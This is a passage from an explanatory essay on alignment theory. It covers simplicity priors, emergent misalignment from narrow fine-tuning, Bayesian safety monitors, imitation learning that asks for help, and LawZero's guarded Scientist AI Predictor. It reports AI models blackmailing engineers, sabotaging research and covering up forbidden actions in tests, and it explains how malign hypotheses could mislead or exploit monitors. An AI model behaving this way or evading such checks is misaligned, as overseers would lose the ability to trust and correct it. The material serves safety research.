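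Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, makes this precise for parameters that vary continuously. Let V(ε) be the share of settings whose average loss is within ε of the best possible. For small ε, and leaving out a slowly changing factor,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where λ is called the learning coefficient. Halving the permitted error therefore costs λ bits. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, but a network with many redundant parameters can have a much smaller value.

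The alignment researcher Lucius Bushnaq has used such ideas to link deep learning to Solomonoff's theory. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* presents his idea, from a talk, that the concepts of singular learning theory can be reduced to basic algorithmic information theory. His 2025 post *From SLT to AIT* derives an upper bound on the prediction error of a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are the parameter settings of a network. The bound also covers data unlike what the learner has already seen.

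The reasoning is similar to that behind the bound on total loss for programs, except that a function's share of the parameter settings replaces a program's prior weight. This links the two fields, but neither bound restricts when the errors occur. The new bound also applies to an average over all settings, whereas training produces only one.

Singular learning theory does not by itself explain why functions with large volumes should be the useful ones. In the discussion under *My criticism of singular learning theory*, a defender of the theory accepts that resolving the main dispute will require something specific to neural networks, beyond what holds for all singular models.

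Another argument concerns the weight norm, which measures the overall size of a network's parameters and which many training methods penalize. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimizing this norm is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. Its title proposes that the minimum norm equals Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. The paper also cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that connects the norm to the size of a circuit of logic gates.

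Priors based on program length and circuit size have very different consequences for deception. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* notes that a function can easily have a short program but no small circuit, because the program may take a long time to run. A prior based on circuit size would therefore give negligible weight to Christiano's slow universes.

Whether a circuit or a program is the better model of a network depends on whether the network can repeat its own steps. A network with a fixed number of layers computes a circuit. To match the shortest program in general, it would have to reuse the same parameters for as many steps as the program needs. A language model that writes out long reasoning reuses its parameters for each new word, which makes it somewhat more like a program. The results on norms thus support the view that time penalties are partly built into networks,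 but less so for models that reason at length before answering.

### Simple features that are wrong

A preference for simplicity can lead a network to ignore the feature its designers care about. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars and the other paired 1 with trucks, so a network could identify the class from either half. The trained networks used only the digits. When the researchers shuffled the digits, accuracy fell to about chance, but shuffling the photographs made almost no difference.

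The networks could have learned about vehicles, but training did not reward them for it. Mingard and colleagues found a related result in their small networks, which typically learned a function simpler than the target when the training set contained half the answers.

More data can overcome a shortcut that sometimes fails. Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while the intended feature takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per label on average, so the intended feature gives the shorter total description after about 3,100 examples. If the shortcut is right on every training example, its total description stays shorter no matter how much data is added.

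A direct translator and a human imitator are likewise equally accurate rules when both answer every training question correctly. Shah's experiment supports the concern that a network will learn one such rule and neglect the other. But a preference for simplicity would favor the translator if it were the simpler of the two, and comparing digits with trucks does not show which is simpler. The networks in the experiment also did not deceive anyone, since relying on digits requires no goal and no reason to hide one.

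### General misalignment from narrow training

Large language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can fine-tune them, or train them further on a small data set, and see how far the effects extend beyond the subject of that data. Models fine-tuned on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, or on computer code with security flaws may start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

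Turner, Soligo and colleagues asked in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) why models learn to be generally harmful when learning only to give bad medical advice would be enough. They showed that the narrow alternative is possible by training a model with a penalty for changing its answers outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but did little harm elsewhere.

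General misalignment was more efficient, meaning that it fitted the bad advice better for a given size of change to the parameters. It was also more stable, meaning that it kept fitting better when the researchers disturbed those changes. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted toward general misalignment.

These measures are close to the ones in the theory. An efficient solution needs a smaller norm, and a stable one probably occupies a larger volume of parameter settings. A separate paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, studied the change inside a 14-billion-parameter model by restricting fine-tuning to very small additions in nine of its layers. These additions were enough to make the model misaligned, which suggests that it already represents something like general harmfulness and needs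 few new parameters to act on it. If so, "give harmful advice" is a shorter instruction than "give harmful advice, but only about medicine".

This result supports one part of Hubinger's and Carlsmith's reasoning, that a goal adds little complexity if the model already has the concept. It does not support the claim that training favors deceptive goals. Training rewarded openly bad answers, and the models gave them. No model had to behave well in training while waiting for a chance to misbehave, so the experiment tests misaligned behavior rather than deception.

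This experiment may even count slightly against deception. A rule with an exception was harder to learn and less stable than a general rule, and a deceptive model behaves well except in certain cases. But the model's goal could be perfectly general, with the exceptions coming from its reasoning about when to act, and the experiment does not test such a model.

Later studies found the spread of misalignment hard to prevent by tuning the training process. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning schedules, which control the size of training steps over time. None kept the model better aligned in general while fitting the narrow data at least as well. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to find, though the paper tested only one model and one type of data.

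Other work makes the effect look less reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but much of this was a response to the length of the answers. With length held constant, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment, which is at odds with the consistent internal representation in the title of Soligo's paper.

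The standard test has a similar weakness. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined why studies disagree about whether mixing harmless data into training prevents the effect. In models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, much of the disagreement came from the test, because longer questions substantially changed the measured misalignment. Any single misalignment rate is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use than the comparison between the general and narrow solutions is of what is easy to learn.

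### Training that changes more than the test score

Even if general harmfulness is easy to learn from narrow data, experiments at the AI company Anthropic suggest that how easily a model learns general good behavior depends heavily on the data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop the company's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model acting on its own could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases on average.

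They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then trained it on new responses in which the AI more often reasoned about its values as well as declining, and the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling this data to about 85 million tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) lowered the rate to about 1%.

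A very different data set did equally well with 3 million tokens. In it, the AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas but never faces one itself. The model trained on it also did best overall on a broader automated check for misaligned behavior. Answer quality mattered a great deal. The misalignment rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles.

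Training on near-copies of the test generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can hide misalignment without removing much of it.

Training on narrow bad advice changed models' behavior generally in the experiments of Turner, Soligo and colleagues, while the narrow good examples here had a mostly narrow effect. A general rule is therefore not always the easiest for a network to learn. Which rule is easiest seems to depend on what the model has already learned. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training leaves gaps, a model falls back on expectations from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. As evidence, Claude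 Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide a cleaner comparison. They trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then fine-tuned them identically. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. Because the fine-tuning was the same, the difference must come from the state of the models before fine-tuning.

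At the time of safety training, the relevant prior for a large model includes everything the model learned from its text, unlike the prior that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured by drawing random parameters. Developers can also change it. This weakens any argument that bases a goal's probability after training on its abstract simplicity alone. Hubinger's pointers could still play a role, because text that describes the intended goal well should also make that goal easier to point to.

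A model trained on documents that describe its intended values may not want what they describe. After this training, models answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what the model itself thinks. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a description of its intended values without fully applying it to itself, as Hubinger's argument requires of a deceptive model. But the models disclosed the difference when asked, and a schemer would have good reason to hide it.

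A deceptive model might also pass all of these tests by recognizing that they are tests. The experimental models were pretrained before Anthropic published the original blackmail scenarios, so their pretraining data could not have included them, but the models might still have recognized the situations as likely tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot rule out dangerous actions in other situations. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and did not systematically study how the methods perform as models get larger.

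Anthropic's later assessment was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes in *Teaching Claude Why*, which came from trying many data sets and keeping those whose effects generalized. Poor generalization is a reason not to assume that a model has acquired the intended goal because it behaves well in training. But it can occur without a hidden goal, since a model may just have learned a habit that applies to too few situations.

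Lindsey also reports that AI systems, including Claude, have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is closer to deception than giving bad medical advice is, but a model might hide a forbidden action only to finish its current task, with no plan beyond it. Determining whether a model had a longer-term plan requires evidence about what it was computing when it acted, and Lindsey's team now spends much of its effort on such investigations.

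Lindsey observes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This weakens Carlsmith's case for making models plan in readable text, where developers might see them scheming, because a model that can work out more in a single pass would have to write down less of a deceptive plan. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

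## Monitors that consider every plausible theory

If developers cannot tell what a model is planning from its written reasoning, they can still check each action it proposes with a Bayesian safety monitor. The monitor estimates the probability of harm from a posterior over theories of the world, so a malign hypothesis can distort the estimate. How much damage the hypothesis can do depends on whether the monitor averages the theories' predictions or uses the most pessimistic one.

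In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study the pessimistic version. They compare the theories to a committee whose members all hold views that fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The others may outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never lower than that member's estimate. The monitor therefore takes the highest harm probability among the theories with enough posterior weight, and refuses the action if it exceeds a threshold.

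The idea goes back to Bengio's blog post from the same year, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. The post proposed a simplicity prior over theories and a rule that rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts it would cause major harm.

### Independent and dependent data

The simpler of the oracle paper's two main results covers observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Bengio and colleagues assume that one of the theories is true and has a prior above zero, and that no two theories predict the observations identically. Under these assumptions, the true theory's posterior approaches 1 as data accumulate.

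For each proposed action, the monitor multiplies every theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory. It finds the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, this estimate cannot fall below the true theory's harm probability, because a theory with a lower posterior can have a larger product only if its harm probability is higher.

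Nobody knows in advance how much data this takes, and the monitor can fail before then. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.01 and gives an action a 90% chance of causing harm, while a false theory has a posterior of 0.99 and gives it a 2% chance. The products of posterior and harm probability are 0.009 and 0.0198, so the monitor uses the false theory and estimates the risk at 2%.

The assumptions also exclude malign hypotheses. Under each theory, every observation has the same distribution, so no theory can predict well for years and then change. No two theories can agree about all the observations and differ only about harm.

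The result for dependent data drops these restrictions. The true theory's posterior may then never approach 1, because a false theory can match its predictions indefinitely, but the posterior is unlikely to fall very far. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times the true theory's prior. If the prior is 1/1,000, for example, there is at most a 1% chance that the posterior will ever fall below 1/100,000.

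The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior, which cannot rise on average when the true theory generates the data. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival theory, with equal weight, predicts heads every time. The true theory's posterior starts at 1/2, so its inverse starts at 2. Heads would lower the posterior to 1/3 and tails would raise it to 1, so the inverse becomes 3 or 1 with equal probability and still averages 2. A positive quantity that cannot rise on average has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare such a quantity to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding.

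They also show that this limit is nearly the best possible. Suppose the true theory gives the first bit a 1% chance of being 1, a rival gives it a 100% chance, and the two make identical predictions afterward. If the first bit is a 1, the odds favoring the true theory over the rival fall by a factor of 100 and never recover.

The monitor therefore needs a set of theories large enough to include a true theory that has been unlucky. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and picks a cut-off, α. The theory ranked n belongs to the set if

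P(theory n | data) ≥ α × [P(theory 1 | data) + … + P(theory n | data)].

If four theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03 and the cut-off is 0.1, only the first two qualify. The third falls short because its weight is less than 0.097, a tenth of the first three theories' combined weight.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest harm probability that any theory in the set assigns to each action the monitor considers is at least as high as the true one. For example, if the prior is 1/1,000 and δ is 1%, α has to be below 1/100,000.

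### Reassuring and alarming theories

A false theory can mislead a monitor by predicting too little harm or too much. The table shows how two monitors respond to each kind of error. Both monitors block actions with an estimated risk above 5%, and the cut-off is low enough to keep both theories in the set.

| Theories and their posteriors | Averaging monitor | Worst-case monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False theory (0.99) predicts no harm; true theory (0.01) gives harm a probability of 0.9 | Estimates 0.009 and allows the action | Estimates 0.9 and blocks it |
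| False theory (0.01) predicts certain harm from every action; true theory (0.99) predicts none | Estimates 0.01 and allows the action | Estimates 1 and blocks every action |

In the first row, the averaging monitor allows a dangerous action because a malign hypothesis has most of the weight. The worst-case monitor blocks the action because the true theory is in the set, however small its weight. In the second row, a theory with 1% of the weight disables the worst-case monitor but barely affects the average.

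Agents inside a malign hypothesis could also use this veto selectively. As long as the true theory stays in the set, they cannot get approval for an action that is too dangerous according to that theory. But they could block every safe action except the one they prefer, and so influence what the user does. Blocking every action can also be dangerous, for example if the monitor checks the decisions of a system that runs a hospital.

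More data may not remove an alarming theory, because no observation can contradict a forecast of harm from an action that the monitor has blocked. Bengio considers it fairly harmless for a monitor to include incorrect theories, since they only make it more cautious than necessary. That is reasonable if there are only a few such theories, but not if there is an alarming theory for every possible action.

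A worst-case monitor can also help against the human imitator's kind of error, in which a system learns what people will believe instead of what is true. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the records will show harm. As long as the records are correct, the two make the same predictions, so the data cannot distinguish them. If someone falsifies the records, the true theory loses weight to the second one. Until then, both are very likely to be in the set if the cut-off is low enough. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the true theory, the monitor can block the first attempt. An averaging monitor might not, if the theory about records has most of the weight.

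### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these monitors in a small simulated game. An agent chooses among ten slot machine levers for up to 25 turns. Each lever has ten visible features, each present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the lever's average reward. Each of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible lists is a theory, and all have the same prior. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the agent dies. The agent prefers levers with high expected rewards, so its aim conflicts with safety.

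They compared an averaging monitor, worst-case monitors with different cut-offs, the rule for independent data, and a monitor that knew the true theory. They ran 10,000 episodes for a range of risk thresholds. An episode also ended if a monitor blocked every lever.

With a threshold of 10% per action, the agent often died even when the monitor knew the true theory. If every action had a 10% risk, the agent would die in about 93% of 25-turn episodes. A limit on each action therefore does not keep the total risk low. (In the later design for the Scientist AI Predictor, Bengio and colleagues set one limit for each answer and another for the system's whole period of use.)

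The averaging monitor prevented all deaths at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones. The worst-case monitor's results depended heavily on its cut-off, α. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. In between, it performed about as well as the averaging monitor, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as a worst-case monitor with a low α, although the game violates that rule's assumptions.

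Since each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, the guarantee applies only to cut-offs below that. In a separate test in which nothing blocked the agent or ended the episode, monitors with higher cut-offs still overestimated the risk far more often than the guarantee requires, but mainly for fairly safe actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, monitors with high cut-offs usually underestimated the risk.

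None of the 1,024 theories was deceptive, and each reward also provided evidence about the other levers, so the averaging monitor never faced a persistent false majority. The game therefore measures the drawbacks of extra caution in a setting where that caution is unlikely to help.

### A cut-off below 2^(−1000)

A simplicity prior makes that problem much worse. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior is about 2^(−1000). For the theory to stay in the set with 99% probability, α must be below a hundredth of that prior, or about 2^(−1007).

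Suppose the true theory now has nearly all the posterior weight. A rival theory agrees with it except in predicting that the next action will kill everyone. If this exception takes 100 extra bits to describe, the rival has 2^(−100) of the true theory's weight, because both have predicted the past equally well. The rival has practically no effect on an average. But the worst-case monitor's set includes almost any theory with more than 2^(−1007) of the true theory's weight, so it includes this rival and any other with an exception of up to about 1,000 bits. A thousand bits can store about 125 letters of ordinary text, which is enough to describe most actions and a disaster that might follow. The monitor would therefore block almost every action, even if no theory contained any agents.

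Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems. They note that some simple theories might classify harmless actions as harmful and still fit the data, however much there is.

The monitor could use a higher cut-off if it first learned from a lot of data and then treated the resulting posterior as its prior. The same guarantee would apply from then on, with the true theory's posterior weight in place of its original prior. If that weight is one half, α can be almost as high as 1/200, which excludes any rival whose exception takes ten bits or more.

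Suppose instead that a malign hypothesis is 35 bits ahead of the true theory. The true theory then has about 2^(−35) of the weight, so α must be below about 2^(−42) for the same 99% guarantee. The set would include copies of the leading hypothesis with alarming exceptions of about 40 bits. Each additional bit of the malign hypothesis's lead allows exceptions one bit longer.

The downside of worst-case caution therefore depends on the same disputed difference in length as the threat it is meant to counter. Designers do not know the true theory's current share, and if they overestimate it, they may set α too high and lose the guarantee.

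A different language for theories might help. Bengio suggests one in which a theory can refer to existing human knowledge, so that an accepted scientific theory needs little more than a citation. Picking one article from an encyclopedia of a million takes about 20 bits. A shorter true theory would have a higher prior, which would allow a higher cut-off. But encyclopedias also have articles on disasters, so alarming theories would get shorter too.

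### An imitator that asks for help

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might limit over-caution. Their cut-off comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which relied on such a mentor. The system it describes learns to act as the mentor would and asks the mentor to choose when its leading hypotheses disagree. Cohen also disputed Christiano's argument about the universal prior.

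The imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and selects a set of leading models with the same cut-off rule. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help. For example, if one model assigns 90% to action A and 10% to action B, and another assigns 20% and 80%, the imitator chooses A 20% of the time, chooses B 10% of the time, and asks for help the other 70%.

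If the true model is in the set and rules out a catastrophic action, the imitator never takes that action on its own, whatever the malign models predict. An alarming model has less power here than in a monitor that can only block. It can trigger a query, but the answer is evidence about which model is right, and a model that keeps predicting the wrong answers soon loses weight.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, the agent makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a particular mix of restaurants over time and quits if it becomes clear that the recommendations follow a different mix. There are 531,441 possible models of the agent, all with the same prior, and α is 10^(−14).

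In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients need a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help in about 4% of those steps. In one run, it was still very cautious after 1,000 steps. By then the leading model had nearly all the weight and gave one recommendation a probability of 22%, but other models in the set gave it between 11% and 44%, so the imitator used the lowest estimate, 11%.

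Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior. In the example, the chance of losing it is at most about five in a billion. They also limit how often the imitator asks:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12),

where θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite even over an infinite number of steps, so questions must become rare. But for the travel agent, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10^50, while the imitator needed only 487 questions. Because α must be smaller than w, the limit grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. With a prior of 2^(−1000), it exceeds 2^4000. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and do not know whether anyone can improve on it.

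Another of their theorems covers whole sequences of events. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The theorem holds in environments that never reset, where one mistake can change everything that follows. However, "extremely unlikely" is a very strict condition. For a full run of the travel example, the theorem's limit on the imitator's probability falls below 100% only for events that would have a probability of less than about e^(−6 × 10^19) with the demonstrator in charge.

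### How many questions a malign model can force

Cohen presented the imitator to AI safety researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The inner alignment problem is that training may select a model with its own goals. Much of the discussion was about whether the number of questions could be kept manageable in practice.

In a difficult case described by Christiano, there are N equally probable models of a person, only one of them correct, and N decisions to make. On one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the false models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one false model recommends against the correct action and the rest recommend it. The imitator cannot tell whether the one model that disagrees is the correct one, so it has to ask every time. This takes about 1/w questions, where w is the probability of the correct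 model. Christiano thought that w might be less than 2^(−10^14) for a detailed model of a person.

Cohen agreed that this case requires about N questions but found it far-fetched. Most false models are bad at predicting, and at least half of those with more weight than the true one would probably fail on the first paragraph they had to predict. The number of questions therefore grows at first only with the logarithm of 1/w. Once the incompetent models are gone, the number depends on how much weight the malign models have compared with the true one.

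Kosoy made this precise for a simplified case with two possible answers and models that make definite predictions. Let m be an upper limit on the combined prior of all malign models, and p a lower limit on the prior of the true model. For each answer, the system adds up the priors of the surviving models that predict it. It answers by itself only if one answer leads by more than m or if all surviving models agree. In the first case, the malign models' combined prior is too small to have changed the result, and in the second, the true model agrees with the answer.

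Early on, each question eliminates about half of the surviving weight. After that, each question eliminates at least one model with a weight of at least p. This takes about log₂(1/m) + m/p questions in total, or about 1,010 if m is one in 1,000 and p is one in a million.

Christiano accepted this analysis for people who behave predictably, and expected the number of questions to grow with the square of m/p for people who sometimes act at random. But he thought there was a significant chance that m/p is 2^100 or more. He argued that if models take a trillion bits to describe, it would not be surprising for the intended model to be 100 bits longer than a malign one. The imitator would then need around 10^30 questions.

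Cohen expected the true model to be shorter than a malign one. A malign model has to compute both the correct prediction and when to depart from it, so the part that computes the correct prediction should be shorter than the whole. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the program that contains it, since a short program can write a longer one and then run it. This is true of programs in general, and it applies to any short program that simulates a universe whose inhabitants construct a long model of a person. But it does not show that the shortest malign model of a person is shorter than the shortest honest one.

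They also disagreed about when malign models would choose to make false predictions. Christiano's difficult case requires these predictions to come at different times, because a single question can eliminate all the models that err at the same time. Cohen saw no reason for an individual model to cooperate, since the first to err would lose its weight and only the others would benefit. Christiano answered that a question is more likely at a moment that many models choose, so a competent model would pick a less crowded one for its own sake. Cohen replied that while the true model stays in the set, any harmful false prediction triggers a question, so a model that understood this would never gain by making one. The malign models might then wait forever, and the imitator would do what the person would have done.

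Cohen has since defended imitation learning more generally. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and conclude that the arguments are flawed. The six include Christiano's argument from 2016 and Hubinger's about deceptive alignment.

### Running many models at once

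The method would not be competitive with ordinary AI systems even if it asked a manageable number of questions. Christiano expected efficient learning algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time, whereas Kosoy's method might have to run about m/p of them. At a ratio of 1,000, each prediction would already take about 1,000 times as much compute. One commenter added that an imitator cannot do much better than the person it imitates. Cohen answered that the method is about prediction, and that a planning system could use predictions made in the same cautious way.

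Hubinger objected that neural network training finds one network, probably one that is easy to reach in small steps, rather than keeping a large collection of models and tracking the weight given to each. Developers could train several networks from different random starts, as Kosoy suggested, but Hubinger pointed to evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly. If they all make the same mistake, their agreement is not evidence of safety. Another commenter, Vlad Mikulik, had the same worry, and Cohen agreed that the solution applied only to idealized Bayesian reasoning.

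Hubinger first thought the proof assumed the problem away, but withdrew this objection after Rohin Shah pointed out that Bayesian updating can itself select a model with its own goals. The imitator provably limits the damage from such a model, so it addresses a form of the problem, though not the form Hubinger considers most dangerous.

Christiano also asked whether it is always safe to stop and wait for a person. If many systems rely on similar hypotheses, an unusual event could make all of them stop at once, just when people most need them. A worst-case monitor has the same weakness, and the problem is more serious if nobody is available to answer its queries.

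Setting the cut-off too high removes the protection. Koen Holtman, another commenter, imagined ten billion equally probable models and a cut-off α of one in 10,000. The set then contains only 10,000 models, and almost certainly not the true one. If all the false models predict the same fatal action at the same moment, the imitator takes it without asking the demonstrator, who would then be dead and unable to answer later questions. With α below one in ten billion, the set contains every model, including the true one, which prevents this.

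The guarantees for both the monitor and the imitator assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly true. Bengio and colleagues describe what can happen when none is. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories give heads a probability of 60% and 40%. The evidence drifts back and forth at random, so each theory will forever alternate between having almost all the weight and almost none. Each theory will therefore drop out of the set at some point, whatever the cut-off. If only one theory correctly predicts that some action is harmful, the monitor may approve the action while that theory is excluded.

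This assumption is easier to satisfy for an imitator than for a monitor. In the post, Cohen notes that an imitator can be larger than the person it models, whereas a monitor that predicts the effects of actions has to model a world that includes its own computer. Cohen suggests that a theory of the world outside the computer could count as true, provided the computer keeps working normally. Kosoy responded that this leaves out hypotheses that attack through the physical side effects of running them instead of through their predictions. Taking the minimum or maximum over a set of predictions doesn't protect against such an attack, because the damage occurs while the computer is calculating those predictions.

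## Monitors trained to approximate the posterior

The guarantees for Bengio's 2024 monitor and Cohen's imitator require an exact posterior. Nobody can calculate one for theories about the whole world, so a practical monitor would have to be a neural network that approximates the posterior. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched in 2025, hopes to train such a network, the Scientist AI Predictor. The network might make dangerous errors in approximating the posterior, or it might accurately copy a misleading one. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues prove a theorem about the network's errors but mostly assume that the posterior is sound.

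### Statements, probabilities and a guardrail

The Predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns 5% for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Contextualization turns most of the training text into records of who said what, so the Predictor has to infer which claims are true.

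The network is trained to approximate a posterior over causal models, with a prior that favors shorter ones. Each causal model is a program that gives a rule for determining whether each statement is true, based on other statements and chance. The training objective reaches zero only when the network's answer to every question equals the posterior's.

A surrounding program, the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a designated harm if the answer is released and if it is not. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm. If the chance of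 harm would otherwise be 1%, releasing the answer raises the log-odds by about 3.7, far too much for a harm of this kind.

The same guardrail could check the actions of another AI system. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this would be its first use. Designers could describe the harm in ordinary language instead of defining it mathematically. If the description were ambiguous, the Predictor should give a less confident answer, which would make the guardrail more likely to reject the action.

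### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor rewarded for accuracy can earn its reward by changing what happens. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Bengio adds that a predictor trained to be right in the long run might lie to get more computing power, or to make the world easier to predict.

LawZero's remedy is consequence-invariance, which means training must never reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. The rule applies to the objective, the updates to the network and the choice among saved versions. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of past data, but it can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Observations made after its release can enter the data for a later training run. If developers kept or scrapped whole designs according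 to their effects in use, they would reintroduce selection by consequences.

Publishing a forecast can make it come true. If voters follow a trusted forecaster, a prediction that either candidate will win could turn out to be correct. The scaffold therefore looks for a forecast that the Predictor would still give after conditioning on its publication. If there are several, the scaffold chooses by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest estimated harm.

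Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance formally. They consider relabelings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin flip. Training is consequence-invariant if no such relabeling affects it.

Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. If the Predictor's published forecast of a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, the actual chance equals the forecast. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so accuracy alone would not stop a Predictor from steering the marker to +10. It could forecast 75% when the marker was below +10 and 25% when it was above. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot do this, because left and right are interchangeable. If it pulls the marker right at +5, it must pull it left at −5, but steering to +10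 requires a pull to the right at both. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image.

The protection is therefore only as strong as the symmetries available. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyze how many symmetries a realistic harm would have. They also require only the training process to be invariant, because lopsided errors will break the network's invariance.

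### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Even without a reward for causing harm, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Theorem 5.26, the paper's main safety result, limits the probability of this. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if releasing its guarded answers would raise the log-odds of harm, over the whole deployment, by more than a limit the designers choose. It also sorts Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior's. Two numbers then matter:

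- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks' parameters are random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability that the trained network is dangerous is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share of each band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, the product of those two limits, so the average over all bands is too. The bound holds even if training moves Predictors from high-loss bands to low-loss ones. But if training multiplied the share by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing.

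Like Hubinger's proof about small circuits, this proof doesn't depend on what "dangerous" means. It doesn't use consequence-invariance either, which is only a reason to expect C_bad to be small. The safety case therefore depends on two numbers that, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can compute directly in practice.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything a randomly initialized network could not do without incredible luck. The guarantee is weaker than this may sound, because R_shell compares the trained Predictor with random networks that have the same loss. A typical random network can do almost nothing, but one that happens to have the same low loss as the Predictor is about as accurate, so it is capable too.

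Bengio's team proposed the Scientist AI in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In the online discussion of it, one commenter imagined drawing a network's parameters at random until the loss was low, and said people would not consider this method safer than ordinary training. R_shell is the chance that this method produces a dangerous Predictor, at the level of loss where that chance is highest.

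### Ten thousand errors from one rule

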